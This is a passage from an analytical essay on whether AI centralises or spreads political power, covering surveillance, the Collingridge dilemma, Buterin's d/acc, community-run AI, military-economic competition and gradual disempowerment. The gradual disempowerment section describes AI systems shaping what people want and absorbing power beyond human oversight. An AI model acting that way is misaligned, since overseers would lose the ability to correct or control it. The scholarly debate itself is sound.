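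Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to help governments that are becoming autocratic more than it helps established autocracies. China spent decades building a network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and police stations, and then added digital tools. A government without such a network can now buy a ready-made surveillance package, often sold as a "safe city". Carrozza and colleagues do not say how much weight each of their three conditions carries, so it is unclear what they would expect of a country with an active civil society but weak courts.

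The introduction to the special issue argues that asking whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy on the whole "misses the point", because AI works through many mechanisms. Organising research by mechanism is sensible, but a parliament voting on a surveillance budget has to guess at the average effect, which a list of mechanisms does not provide.

### Cheaper surveillance

The integration argument can also make the tool seem irrelevant. *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?* takes the middle position that artefacts make certain actions more likely in given circumstances. A tool that makes one harmful kind of integration much easier will lead to more of it, even if every government remains free to refuse.

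Surveillance is the obvious example, because AI can do much of the work that secret police such as the Securitate needed agents and informers to do. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Anastasopoulos and Lian, doubts that AI can deliver large-scale predictive control, but accepts that it may make repression cheaper in the short run.

Defenders of the integration argument can answer that AI also makes it easier to watch the government. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes Rosie, software that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to search parliamentarians' expense claims for suspicious items and publish the results. He thinks AI could help citizens check politicians more generally, provided that AI agents serve their users and the companies behind them have little central influence over what the agents say.

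But Rosie cannot make a politician repay anything. Someone else has to act on what it finds, such as a prosecutor, a newspaper editor or the voters, whereas the police can act on their own findings. This makes the conclusion that AI need not centralise power less reassuring. Carrozza and colleagues concede part of this, writing that for countries that are becoming autocratic, AI is "on balance more enabling than constraining".

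### Choices that harden

Choices about how to integrate a technology also become harder to change over time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, when people can still control a technology, they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

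In the complaints system's first year, few people would predict that the security service will one day want the letters. By the tenth year, the ministries have dismissed the staff who read them, the courts rely on the model's summaries, and a supplier depends on the contract for its income. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes such groups as constituencies that form around a technology and obstruct later control because they have an interest in its survival. Carrozza and colleagues make the same point about facial recognition. Once a government has connected a camera network to its national identity database, any later government will find the system politically and logistically difficult to remove.

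Safeguards can also help a later government abuse its power. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models a government that makes AI-assisted decisions easy to oversee by giving officials stable criteria and repeatable checks. A later government inherits these and can study them from the inside to find abuses that the checks will not catch. This result comes from a formal model, not observed cases, so it does not show how common the risk is.

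Because a technology becomes harder to change as it becomes established, the claim that its effects depend on how people integrate it is truest at the start. Collingridge advised keeping later changes easy. Genus and Stirling report that he favoured keeping several technical options available, preferring low fixed costs when the cost of correcting a mistake is unknown, and building systems from many small units instead of a few very large ones. A country that followed this advice might let each city choose its own complaints software and require all of it to export records in a common format. The country would lose some economies of scale, but one city could abandon a bad system without waiting for the rest.

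This gives decentralising design the more modest purpose of keeping mistakes reversible, but someone has to want that. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge offered no guidance on how people with little power could gain influence over such decisions. A ruler who benefits from the archive of complaints has good reason to choose the version that is hardest to remove.

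## The view that decentralising design can keep power spread

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, expects design to do more than keep mistakes reversible. In *Balance of power*, an essay published in December 2025, he accepts much of the case that technology now favours centralised power. He argues that power is concentrating because several old limits on growth have weakened, but that people can create new ones through law and engineering.

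### How a lead grows

His explanation starts with economies of scale. If a party with twice its rival's resources makes more than twice the progress, its lead widens every year.

Suppose a firm with 1 unit of resources adds 0.1 units in a year, and doubling a firm's resources multiplies its yearly gain by 2.2. A firm with 2 units then adds 0.22. The table shows both firms' growth over 30 years.

| Year | Smaller firm | Larger firm | Ratio |
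|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.22 | 2.02 |
| 15 | 4.81 | 11.35 | 2.36 |
| 30 | 34.5 | 105.9 | 3.07 |

The ratio barely changes in the first year, but by year 30 it is above three to one, although the larger firm has done nothing to hold the smaller one back. The smaller firm reaches 2 units in year 7 and then repeats the larger firm's history, so it is always about seven years behind. Because growth keeps speeding up, the same seven-year delay leaves it further and further behind in size.

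If both firms grew by 10% a year, the ratio would stay at two to one. Buterin drew the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that exponential growth preserves the ratios of power between competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens them. He thought a sudden jump would be worst, because whoever made the first big discovery could use it to find all the others before anyone else.

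The example assumes that size has no drawbacks and that neither firm learns from the other. For most of history, both assumptions were false. Distance made large territories hard to rule, large organisations spent much of their effort coordinating themselves, and ideas spread to rivals.

Buterin thinks technology has weakened all three limits. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes him as saying that modern transport made distance less of a constraint on central power and so helped produce the totalitarian empires of the 1940s. AI might also remove the limit on a ruler's attention. OpenAI was then serving more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that a political elite of 500 could similarly control a whole country.

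Proprietary software makes it harder for ideas to spread, because many people can use it but only its owner can change it. A manufacturer who bought a rival's loom could take it apart and build another, whereas a company that pays for a chatbot gets only answers. The company can train its own model on those answers, a method called distillation, but it cannot inspect or alter the original. Use of the technology has spread without any *diffusion of control*, where control means the ability to inspect, modify and run a technology independently.

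### Forcing ideas to spread

One of Buterin's remedies is mandated diffusion, which means laws that make the owners of a technology share it. Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026) proposes a strong version that would require companies to publish the weights of any AI model they offer to the public.

In the example, the smaller firm has to reach 1.11 units after the first year, instead of 1.10, to keep the ratio at two to one. Sharing would have to provide the extra 0.01, which is 1% of the larger firm's initial lead. If both firms' yearly gains were five times as large, sharing would have to provide 5%. So a little copying can cancel out economies of scale, but more is needed as progress speeds up.

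Another remedy is adversarial interoperability, which means connecting a new product to an existing one without the owner's permission. For example, a programmer could write an app that shows posts from a dominant social network in whatever order the reader prefers, so users could avoid the company's ranking without losing contact with their friends. The company can respond with technical blocks or a lawsuit, so the remedy works best where the law protects the programmer.

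Mandated diffusion depends even more on government, because it needs an authority strong enough to make the largest firms share their technology. An elected government might use that authority to divide private power, but an autocrat could use it to get that technology for himself. He is also unlikely to publish what his own security service builds.

### Defence as a way to avoid needing a protector

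Spreading powerful technology also spreads the ability to do harm, which often leads people to ask for a strong central authority. Buterin's wider programme, d/acc, is meant to reduce that need. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. Buterin introduced d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023), after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress through markets. Buterin agreed that technology had brought enormous benefits, but he thought the pursuit of profit alone would not lead to the right technologies.

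Strong defence can help keep power decentralised because people need a protector when attack is easy, and a protector can make his power permanent. Buterin gives the example of Switzerland, where he says difficult invasion and easy trade have helped free government survive. Engineers can make some kinds of attack harder even in countries without Switzerland's mountains.

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a dangerous virus spreading in 2042. People already have filtered air and pocket devices that detect the virus in a breath, and laboratories anywhere can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends after about 60% of people follow basic advice on masks and staying at home, and no government has to track everyone's movements.

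He also explains what happens if one part of the programme is missing. Decentralisation without defence leaves a constant danger of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over. Centralised defences don't protect people when the centre is the danger. If people give up acceleration, whoever secretly keeps developing technology gets ahead.

AI may not help defenders enough. Someone who trains an AI system to manipulate people can measure its success by whether those people change their minds. A defensive system has a harder task because it has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion, and people disagree about where the line is.

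Someone also has to pay for defence. Nielsen points out that Buterin does not specify how markets should change, and that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply. One household's air filter also protects visitors who paid nothing for it, so households will buy too few. Governments can pay for more, but then they choose which defences to fund.

When Buterin advised Gitcoin Grants, a funding scheme for Ethereum-related projects, he proposed letting contributors pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful. Many people hated it. Buterin himself concluded that groups handle harms much worse than benefits, which is partly why even very democratic organisations leave decisions about harm to a central board. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues that distributed systems cope badly with system-wide shocks and need some central functions.

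His proposal for an AI emergency combines central and distributed control. Manufacturers would fit industrial AI hardware with a chip that stops it unless three international bodies all sign an approval every week, and at least one of the three would have no military ties. The aim would be to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. The three bodies would hold a great deal of power, but each approval would cover every machine, so nobody could shut down a rival's hardware and keep their own running. The scheme would still depend on manufacturers fitting the chip to every machine, including those they sell to armies.

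### Trusting the right people

Some people who worry about AI prefer to rely on good leaders. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) criticises what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "plan C". Under this plan, safety-minded AI companies get as far ahead of the others as they can, pause when their systems are about to become dangerously superintelligent, and work on making one safe. They release it just before their rivals catch up.

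Buterin replies that both sides in a conflict usually believe they are right, so people should choose methods that would still work well if everyone used them. Plan C does badly on that test because, if several companies adopt it, they have to race each other for the same lead. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he raises this danger. The plan also needs a large lead, which economies of scale would widen, and nothing in it forces the winner to give that lead up. Buterin suggests instead that developers could store parts of a model's weights in different jurisdictions, so that no single organisation controls the whole model.

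A defender of plan C could answer that splitting a model across countries does nothing about a rival who keeps another model whole. That is a serious problem if the rival is close behind, but it also gives reason to doubt that the companies following plan C would ever feel safe enough to share their power.

### Building distribution in from the start

Scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers use more compute and data, seem to favour whoever can spend the most. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, accepts these laws but denies that they determine who will hold power. In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), he wrote that more computation will produce more intelligence, but people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual autonomy.

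Barak compares today's AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which many on the left hated as part of the military-industrial complex. A group of Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap computers could liberate people, and their movement led to the personal computer. He admits that AI is moving in the opposite direction, towards larger systems in larger data centres, and that concentration of power may be the default.

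Barak is right that a scaling law does not determine who must obey whom. But a more capable system can earn more money, which can buy the compute for a still more capable one. Legislators would have to interrupt that cycle, for example by making the leading firm sell compute to its rivals on equal terms. He does not propose a particular law.

He does say that people should act early. Violent revolutions often lead to authoritarian governments, and he doubts that centralised means can produce a decentralised future. He therefore wants the distribution of power "baked into the DNA" of how people build and deploy AI. He wants to keep power from concentrating in AI systems as well as in their owners, because he thinks even a well-behaved model is no substitute for democracy. His advice fits the Collingridge dilemma, since an arrangement is easiest to change before people depend on it.

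The political scientist Allison Stanger is more specific about what to build. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026), an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, sets four requirements. The table adds a way a government could defeat each one.

| Requirement | What it means | How a government could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Operators can prove what their machines are running, but cannot read what users do | Order operators to run software that reports on users |
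| Federation | Local bodies run their own systems and connect them through open protocols | Fund or license only obedient bodies |
| Portability | Users can take their accumulated history to another provider | Allow only one provider |
| Tiering | Users prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, and the rest stay open | Classify ordinary uses as dangerous and keep the list of names |

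The requirements would make some of these abuses easier to see, but would not rule them out. If operators have to prove what their machines are running, users can tell when the software changes. Portability then lets them leave, if they have somewhere else to go. Stanger thinks this ability to leave turns the other requirements into rights.

Moving AI onto people's own computers would not be enough for her. She describes a new chip that can run a 120-billion-parameter model at home, but the vendor still has control if it writes the permissions and can revise them.

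Her basic unit is a "Kami", a small AI system that serves one community. Its computing power is limited, and it shuts down on a set date unless the community renews it. A county historical society might run one that answers questions about old deeds and newspapers and cites the box where each document is kept. The shutdown date helps keep the decision to adopt a system from becoming hard to reverse, because supporters must win a vote to keep it, whereas normally critics would have to win one to remove it.

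Stanger wants public libraries to host many of these systems. The United States has roughly 9,000 libraries with 17,000 outlets, which are locally governed but already share catalogues and lend to one another. She estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each. The full system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. That is about 2% of what the largest cloud companies are spending on infrastructure each year, but far more than libraries could raise themselves.

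She calls Taiwan evidence that this already works. In 2024, after a wave of deepfake investment scams, its digital ministry recruited 447 demographically representative citizens by text-message lottery to discuss how platforms should respond. Support for compulsory algorithmic transparency fell by 27.5 points after they weighed the trade-offs, while nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content. The government soon put their concerns into law. This is good evidence that ordinary people can deliberate about technology, but not much evidence that a federation of small AI systems could compete with a large company. The reform also happened because a democratic government asked for advice and acted on it.

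### Which community, and who coordinates it?

Alex Chalmers thinks many plans for community control fail before they reach that stage. In Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, he criticises groups such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which want to move authority over AI from companies and regulators to the communities it affects. He traces their ideas to nineteenth-century anarchists and later writers including Mumford and Murray Bookchin, an American theorist who wanted local citizens' assemblies to govern and form federations.

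It is often unclear which community should decide. Bookchin could assume that neighbours formed a community, but an AI system may affect patients in one country, data workers in another and shareholders in a third. Even if everyone agrees which community should decide, an organised minority can take control of it. Chalmers says the people who attend participatory design sessions are usually activists, academics and professionals in the field.

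Stanger's plan partly meets these objections. A library serves a definite area and has a board, and Taiwan's lottery shows how to consult people who would never volunteer for a meeting. Her other example, an online consultation in Warren County, Kentucky, is weaker on this point. Nearly 8,000 people replied when asked what the county should become, which is a lot for a consultation, but about 95% of the county's nearly 150,000 residents did not take part.

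Chalmers's argument about coordination is harder to answer. A federation of small AI systems needs computing hardware, common standards, a way to settle disputes over data, and protection from richer competitors. He thinks communities lack the money, technical skill and legal authority to arrange these by voluntary agreement. So someone has to coordinate them, and the coordinator then has power over them. For example, if one foundation paid for the computers in every library, it could influence all the library boards without changing the software.

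Small systems also have a disadvantage. Chalmers mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a public good that a world of small, specialised models might never have produced.

### Power that answers to several authorities

Chalmers wants to prevent any single body, whether a central authority or a community, from having authority over a whole area of life. Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in the 1830s, saw that a community could be decentralised and still unfree, because neighbours can enforce conformity. He was impressed by the number of associations in America. People belonged to churches, companies and clubs at the same time, and none of these controlled a person's whole life, so someone treated badly by one group could turn to another.

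The American constitution applies a similar idea to government. *Federalist* 51, an essay written to defend the constitution, states the principle that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition".

Elinor Ostrom, an American political economist, studied how such arrangements work in practice. She found communities in Switzerland, Spain, Japan and elsewhere that had managed shared resources successfully, some for centuries, although many economists expected people who share a fishery or a pasture to ruin it unless the state took control or someone owned it privately. She also found many communities that failed. In the ones that lasted, the users made the rules and lived with the results, and they watched one another to learn whether the rules worked. They also had several overlapping ways to catch rule-breakers, so one failure did not ruin the whole system.

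Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, have shared irrigation water for close to a thousand years. The farmers on each canal belong to an association that divides up the water and monitors its members. If two associations disagree, they go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, which has met outside the cathedral every Thursday morning for at least five centuries. The tribunal settles disputes that no association could fairly judge for itself and upholds the basic rules that let local management work, but it does not run the canals. Ostrom called such layered arrangements "nested enterprises".

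*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places Bookchin and Ostrom in the same tradition because both support local self-government and federation. Chalmers separates them because Bookchin gave local assemblies ultimate sovereignty. A designer who follows Bookchin would therefore give a town's assembly full control of its AI system, while one who follows Ostrom would also give an outside body the right to hear complaints against the assembly.

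For AI, Chalmers would rely mostly on existing institutions. Cancer doctors who use an AI tool learn where it fails, so their professional bodies should help govern it. Without any new law, a licensing board could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge those practices more for coverage, and a hospital's purchasing officer could decline to buy the tool.

The protection these checks give depends on how independent they are of each other. Suppose an AI company has a 50% chance of winning over each of three bodies. If the bodies decide independently, the chance that it wins over all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If one minister appoints the heads of all three and they do what he wants, the chance is still 50%, the same as with a single body.

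Professional bodies also have their own interests. A reader commenting on the essay points out that Ostrom's fishing communities both used the fish and wanted to preserve them, whereas taxi drivers might call a driverless car unsafe because it threatens their jobs. If professionals can block any tool that competes with them, patients and passengers may lose more than the AI company does.

Chalmers concedes that his plan cannot undo the concentration of frontier AI production. A few laboratories would still make the most powerful models, and the other institutions could only set conditions on their use. The comparison with Valencia fails on this point, because no company makes the river. A hospital's refusal costs a laboratory some sales but does not affect a model the laboratory uses only internally.

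### What a design has to achieve

A design is an answer to the integration argument only if it leaves power less concentrated, on average across the ways it is likely to be integrated, than the designs people would otherwise have used. It also has to keep doing so after the people in charge have tried to change it.

For decentralised design to keep power spread, people outside the centre must be able to inspect, modify and run the technology themselves. Taking that ability away must require the cooperation of people the centre does not control, and those people must have something they can withhold, such as a key, a signature, money or their own copy. Using a particular technology does not ensure any of this. *Counterweights and Complementarities* favours blockchains as a counterweight to centralised AI but accepts that they do not guarantee decentralisation.

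The earlier invented example can show how durable a design must be. In that example, a technology stops spreading power on average once only a third of cases concentrate it. Suppose a new design spreads power everywhere at first, but each year institutions permanently capture it in some cases. If they capture 4% of the remaining cases each year, they will have captured just over a third after ten years, and the technology will lean slightly towards concentration. At 2% a year, they will have captured about 18%, and the technology will still spread power on average.

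The annual rate will probably be much higher in an autocracy. A library board that refuses a ministry's order needs a court to support it, and a federation needs permission to exist. Designers who want to help people there have to rely on tools that work without official approval, such as software that citizens can copy and run privately.

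## The view that competition decides, whatever the design

The integration argument and the case for decentralising design both assume that somebody can choose. People who hold the competition view agree that a country could spread control of AI among its courts, councils and companies. But if this leaves the country weaker than a neighbour that puts all that control under one office, they expect it to copy the neighbour eventually or lose out to it. They expect the same of a firm that keeps people in charge of decisions its rivals have handed to machines.

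### Through the open door

Lynn White remarked, in a line Kranzberg discussed, that a new device opens a door but doesn't compel anyone to enter. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now works at Google DeepMind, accepts this but told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe had set out the theory ten years earlier in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. Dafoe noticed that scholars mostly used the phrase to dismiss one another, so he separated the claims behind it. The mildest is *technological politics*, the claim that people pursue political aims through what they build. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. *Technological momentum* is the claim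 that a system becomes hard to change once people have sunk money into it, as Americans did when they spread their cities out around the car. Dafoe suspects that writers often exaggerate this effect. The most extreme claim is that technology is an independent force, as in Mumford's writing about "the Machine".

Later historians replied that close study of the past shows people making decisions rather than a Machine. Dafoe agrees, but he thinks such close study cannot explain large patterns that nobody chose, such as the long-term growth in civilisations' energy use. His own theory, *military-economic adaptationism*, explains these patterns by selection. When a new technology appears, most groups ignore it or use it as they like. Then one group organises itself around the technology in a way that increases its wealth or military strength. Its rivals have to do the same or lose resources to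 it. After enough rounds, the surviving groups resemble each other, even if most of their members preferred the old way.

Dafoe argues that this depends mainly on scale. Over a few years in one country, people have a good deal of freedom, so Pinch and Bijker could be right that cyclists and makers negotiated the design of the bicycle. Over centuries and continents, competition leaves fewer options. Suppose that two countries start with equal economies, but one spreads control and therefore grows by 2% a year while its rival grows by 2.5%. After ten years its economy is about 5% smaller than its rival's, which it can probably tolerate. After a century it is 39% smaller. If AI raised the two growth rates to 5% and 10%, the country would fall 37% behind in only ten years. Faster progress therefore shortens the time a country can keep a design it prefers before falling far behind.

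Selection arguments can easily become circular, because a historian can call whatever survived "competitive". Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, avoids this by naming specific advantages. He argues that sovereign territorial states did better than other forms of organisation because they rationalised their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures, and had a greater capacity to wage war. Anyone who applies the argument to AI similarly needs to explain what a centralised country would do better.

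Critics also complain that this kind of theory gives people an excuse, since a company can say it must build a harmful system because somebody else will. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need to know where their efforts will last and where competitive pressure will undo them.

### Two states that would both rather spread control

Competition can make states centralise even if none of them wants to. Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to spread control of their most powerful AI systems or put them under one command. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the people of each state, with A's first.

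| | B spreads control | B centralises |
|---|---|---|
| **A spreads control** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A centralises** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each state does best if both spread control. A state that centralises alone gets 3, because it gains an advantage over its neighbour but its own people lose some of their power over the government. A state that spreads control alone gets nothing, because its neighbour can dictate terms.

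Suppose A thinks that B will spread control with probability *p*. A can expect 4*p* from spreading control and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from centralising it. Spreading control is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be more than two thirds. If A thinks B is 60% likely to spread control, A will centralise, although it would rather not and B would probably have done it no harm. B reasons about A in the same way.

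If centralising alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would do better to centralise whatever B did, so trusting B would not help. But if good defences let a state that spreads control get 1.5 against a centralised rival, A would need to be only one-third confident that B would spread control too. This supports Buterin's emphasis on defence.

The example assumes that governments want what their people want. A ruler who already wants to centralise power can use a threatening neighbour as an excuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether he is doing that or responding to real pressure.

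### Why rulers shared power

If competition always favoured central control, the wide spread of democracy in the past two centuries would be hard to explain. One explanation is that rulers shared power because they needed people.

The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, in *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), draws on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which landowners had more to fear from poor voters than factory owners did. Voters could divide up a landowner's land and go on farming it, but they could not usefully divide a car plant, and its owner could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefited from some of what voters wanted, such as schools that educated future workers. Refusing the poor also became riskier, because they lived close together in cities, could disrupt long supply chains, and served in mass armies.

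Automation would undo most of this. Strikes and refusals to serve achieve nothing if machines do the work and the fighting. People without wages would depend on welfare payments, so they would probably demand more from the owners of the machines, who would get nothing in return. Garfinkel suggests that people today may be living in a period between industrialisation and widespread automation when conditions happen to suit democracy. He put the chance at about four in five that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies than today.

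Much of his pessimism comes from how rare democracy was during the first five thousand years of states, though he admits that economic theory makes the question less clear. This historical record is weak evidence about industrial societies, because nearly all of it predates them. He also gives examples of trends that reversed after a century or two, such as witch-hunting, and of trends that lasted, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, but he does not count how often each happens.

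In *When the Robots Rise* (The National Interest, 2016), Lee Drutman and Yascha Mounk warned that deep inequality would eventually undermine elites' support for democracy. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a paper from the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, reviews the research behind such warnings. It finds that rulers tended to extend the vote when they needed willing soldiers, taxes for wars and educated workers. Growing equality also helped, because the rich had less to fear from redistribution. Democracies then tended to grow faster than autocracies, win more of their wars and make better use of information. Von Knebel thinks AI could weaken all these advantages.

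He finds less support for the popular idea that rulers gave way because they feared an armed public. Libya had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but Gaddafi fell only with the help of NATO aircraft. He also acknowledges a gap in the explanation from education. A factory owner who paid for schools would wait decades for the benefits and share them with every other employer, so profit alone gave him little reason to support them. Modern democracy is so young that all these comparisons depend on few cases.

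Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme version of the danger. If AI and robots could do all human work, a country's output and military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an outcome that may be unlikely but would be catastrophic.

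### How the pressures combine

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from rulers to society as a whole. It argues that the economy, the state and culture have served people fairly well largely because none of them could function without people. This would change if companies, ministries and individuals kept choosing AI over people whenever it did a job better, even if no AI system seized power.

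In the United States, about 60% of national output has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. So people earn much of what they spend by working, and firms make what people want to buy. If AI takes over the work, workers receive less money and firms have less reason to produce what people need. Employers also have to meet minimum wages and safety standards for people, but face few equivalent costs for software. Once people expect a skill to lose its value, they stop learning it, which makes them easier to replace.

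**The state.** Suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 units of tax from wages and 20 from company profits. A strike by a tenth of its workers costs it 8 units. After automation, it gets 20 units from wages and 80 from five equally large AI companies. The same strike now costs it 2 units, while losing one company costs it 16, so the government will probably give more weight to what the companies want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which can do without their citizens' taxes and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

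Culture has always depended on people to spread it, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, so a harmful idea could outlast the communities it ruins. They can also become people's friends, advisers and sources of news, which gives them influence over what people want.

Changes in each of these areas speed up changes in the others. A company that replaces its workers with AI makes more money, which it can spend on lobbying and buying media outlets. More favourable laws and public opinion then let it replace more workers.

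Fixing one area can weaken another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living but rely on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would limit its power but would also help anyone who can manipulate voters.

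Kulveit and colleagues think that much of the power people lose in this scenario could pass, not to other people, but to AI systems that work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. Spreading ownership among many companies would not prevent that, because each company would still be under pressure to let its systems decide.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This is a large assumption, because mass unemployment could lead to general strikes, or to the election of a government that promises to stop the process, while people still have much of their old bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues explain why each step would be tempting but do not estimate how quickly one would lead to the next, so it is unclear whether such a reaction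 would come too late.

### Does competition always favour the centre?

Central control also has disadvantages in competition, since a ruler whose frightened officials send him false reports may lose to one who knows the truth. Von Knebel cites research finding that income per person rises by about 20% after a country becomes democratic. A study of 132 countries over 37 years found that autocracies are generally less innovative in technology, but two other studies found no such link. Von Knebel sees no obvious reason for democracies to keep whatever lead they have once AI does most of the innovating.

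Whether competition centralises power also depends on the setting. *War interaction capacity and the structures of state systems* argues that competition produces larger but more decentralised empires where states are sparse, and larger, more centralised states where they are dense. Competition can speed up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule, which counts against the idea that competition alone decides the outcome. But AI could give states such reasons by making it easier for a capital to supervise distant provinces.

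States have sometimes restrained themselves together. Deudney's *The Philadelphian system* (1995) describes the American Union between 1787 and 1861 as a middle way between anarchy, in which each state must fear attack, and a hierarchy that could become despotic. The Union combined arms control with a balance of power among its members. In the two-state example, a similar agreement would make each side more confident that the other will spread control. The Union's arrangement lasted more than seventy years before it broke down in civil war, so joint restraint is possible but may not last. Such restraint would probably be harder with AI, because a state can count its neighbour's regiments more easily than it can check who commands a model in a data centre. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least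 power.

The dependence argument is at its weakest while machines still need human help. Suppose machines do 95% of the work at a power grid, but the grid fails without the people who do the other 5%. Those people can still shut it down, and their bargaining power may even grow. A ruler can ignore everyone only if machines replace nearly all human labour, including the soldiers and technicians who could turn against him. But ordinary people could lose their influence much earlier, as the thousands of clerks and meter readers who used to work at the grid can no longer threaten to stop work. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

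People also don't lose their influence as soon as they stop being useful. Retired people neither work nor fight, but they vote, and politicians are wary of cutting their pensions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one through decades of living partly on oil money. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, similarly thinks that economic growth and democratic governments' ability to respond may soften AI's effects in advanced democracies. But these protections depend on people. A government that ignored an election today would need officials and soldiers to help it, and some of them would refuse.

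Early action would matter for the same reason. Von Knebel cites research which found that economic development makes a democracy less likely to start sliding towards autocracy but does not help to stop the slide once it has started. The research also found that only a fifth of democracies that start to slide avoid breakdown.

### What a design can still do

Suppose a government gives every citizen an AI model as good as the ones its ministries use. A tax clerk who has lost her job to AI can use the model to write a better letter of complaint and find others in the same position. But she and her colleagues can no longer halt tax collection by refusing to work. Giving people a tool makes them more capable, but it does not restore the bargaining power they lost when their work was no longer needed.

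To get some of it back, they would have to control something that the government or the companies still need. Carvalho thinks that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by denying a country access to systems it relies on. A city that owned some of the hardware running those systems would have a little of the same power, provided the government could not seize it or buy capacity elsewhere. Wealth alone may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. They also warn that the more value a safeguard sacrifices, the stronger companies' incentive to get around it will be.

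In *The New AI Policy Frontier*, Leicht sympathises with proposals to build AI that strengthens individuals instead of replacing them, but argues that present incentives work against this decentralised approach. Developers expect autonomous agents to be more productive than assistants that help a human worker. In chess, people working with a program could beat programs playing alone, but that advantage did not last long. Developers also benefit commercially from selling AI employees, because a firm that has reorganised around them will find it costly to change supplier.

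The public may not resist. Leicht thinks working beside a machine would keep reminding people that they are becoming obsolete, and that many might prefer an undemanding job or a government payment. Decentralising AI would also require policymakers to give up a means of control. He says governments have mostly let a technology decentralise when they recognised its importance too late, as the United States did with the internet, but they already know that AI is important.

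Anyone proposing a decentralised approach also has to explain why rivals will not centralise and win. Leicht would separate civilian from military uses, so that a country could spread control of its economic AI without weakening its defences. But he suspects that abilities useful to a business, such as automating research, will also be useful to an army. He recommends building support in political parties and unions, and starting with small experiments that show decentralised approaches can work. The most useful experiments would compare decentralised systems with centralised ones on price and performance. For example, if a group of hospitals could run its own models as cheaply and as well as a national supplier, it would have no competitive reason to hand them over.

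## Evidence from farming, writing and weapons

Farming, writing and weapons offer the longest record for testing the four views. If some technologies favour central control by nature, features of the crop, script or weapon should predict who ruled, even across societies with very different customs. If the outcome depends on how a society integrates a technology, the same technology should appear under kings in one place and councils in another.

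Researchers who compare past societies usually measure either how many layers of government a society had or how far its rulers had to share decisions. A state with several layers of officials may still answer to an assembly, so the number of layers does not necessarily show how far rulers had to share decisions.

### Water

In *Oriental Despotism* (1957), the German-American historian Karl Wittfogel argued that large-scale irrigation produced despots in places such as Egypt, Mesopotamia and China. Dams and canals needed thousands of labourers working to one plan, and farmers who shared a canal needed someone to decide who got water and when. Whoever organised this could cut off water to anyone who rebelled.

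Archaeologists have since refuted his claim that irrigation created the first states, because states appeared centuries or even millennia before large canals. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, accept this and test the narrower claim that places suited to irrigation are more autocratic today. Strong rulers may build more canals, so the economists measured suitability for irrigation instead of actual canals. They used climate, soil and water data to estimate the share of each country's farmland on which irrigation would more than double the yield. The share is 100% in Egypt and zero in Denmark.

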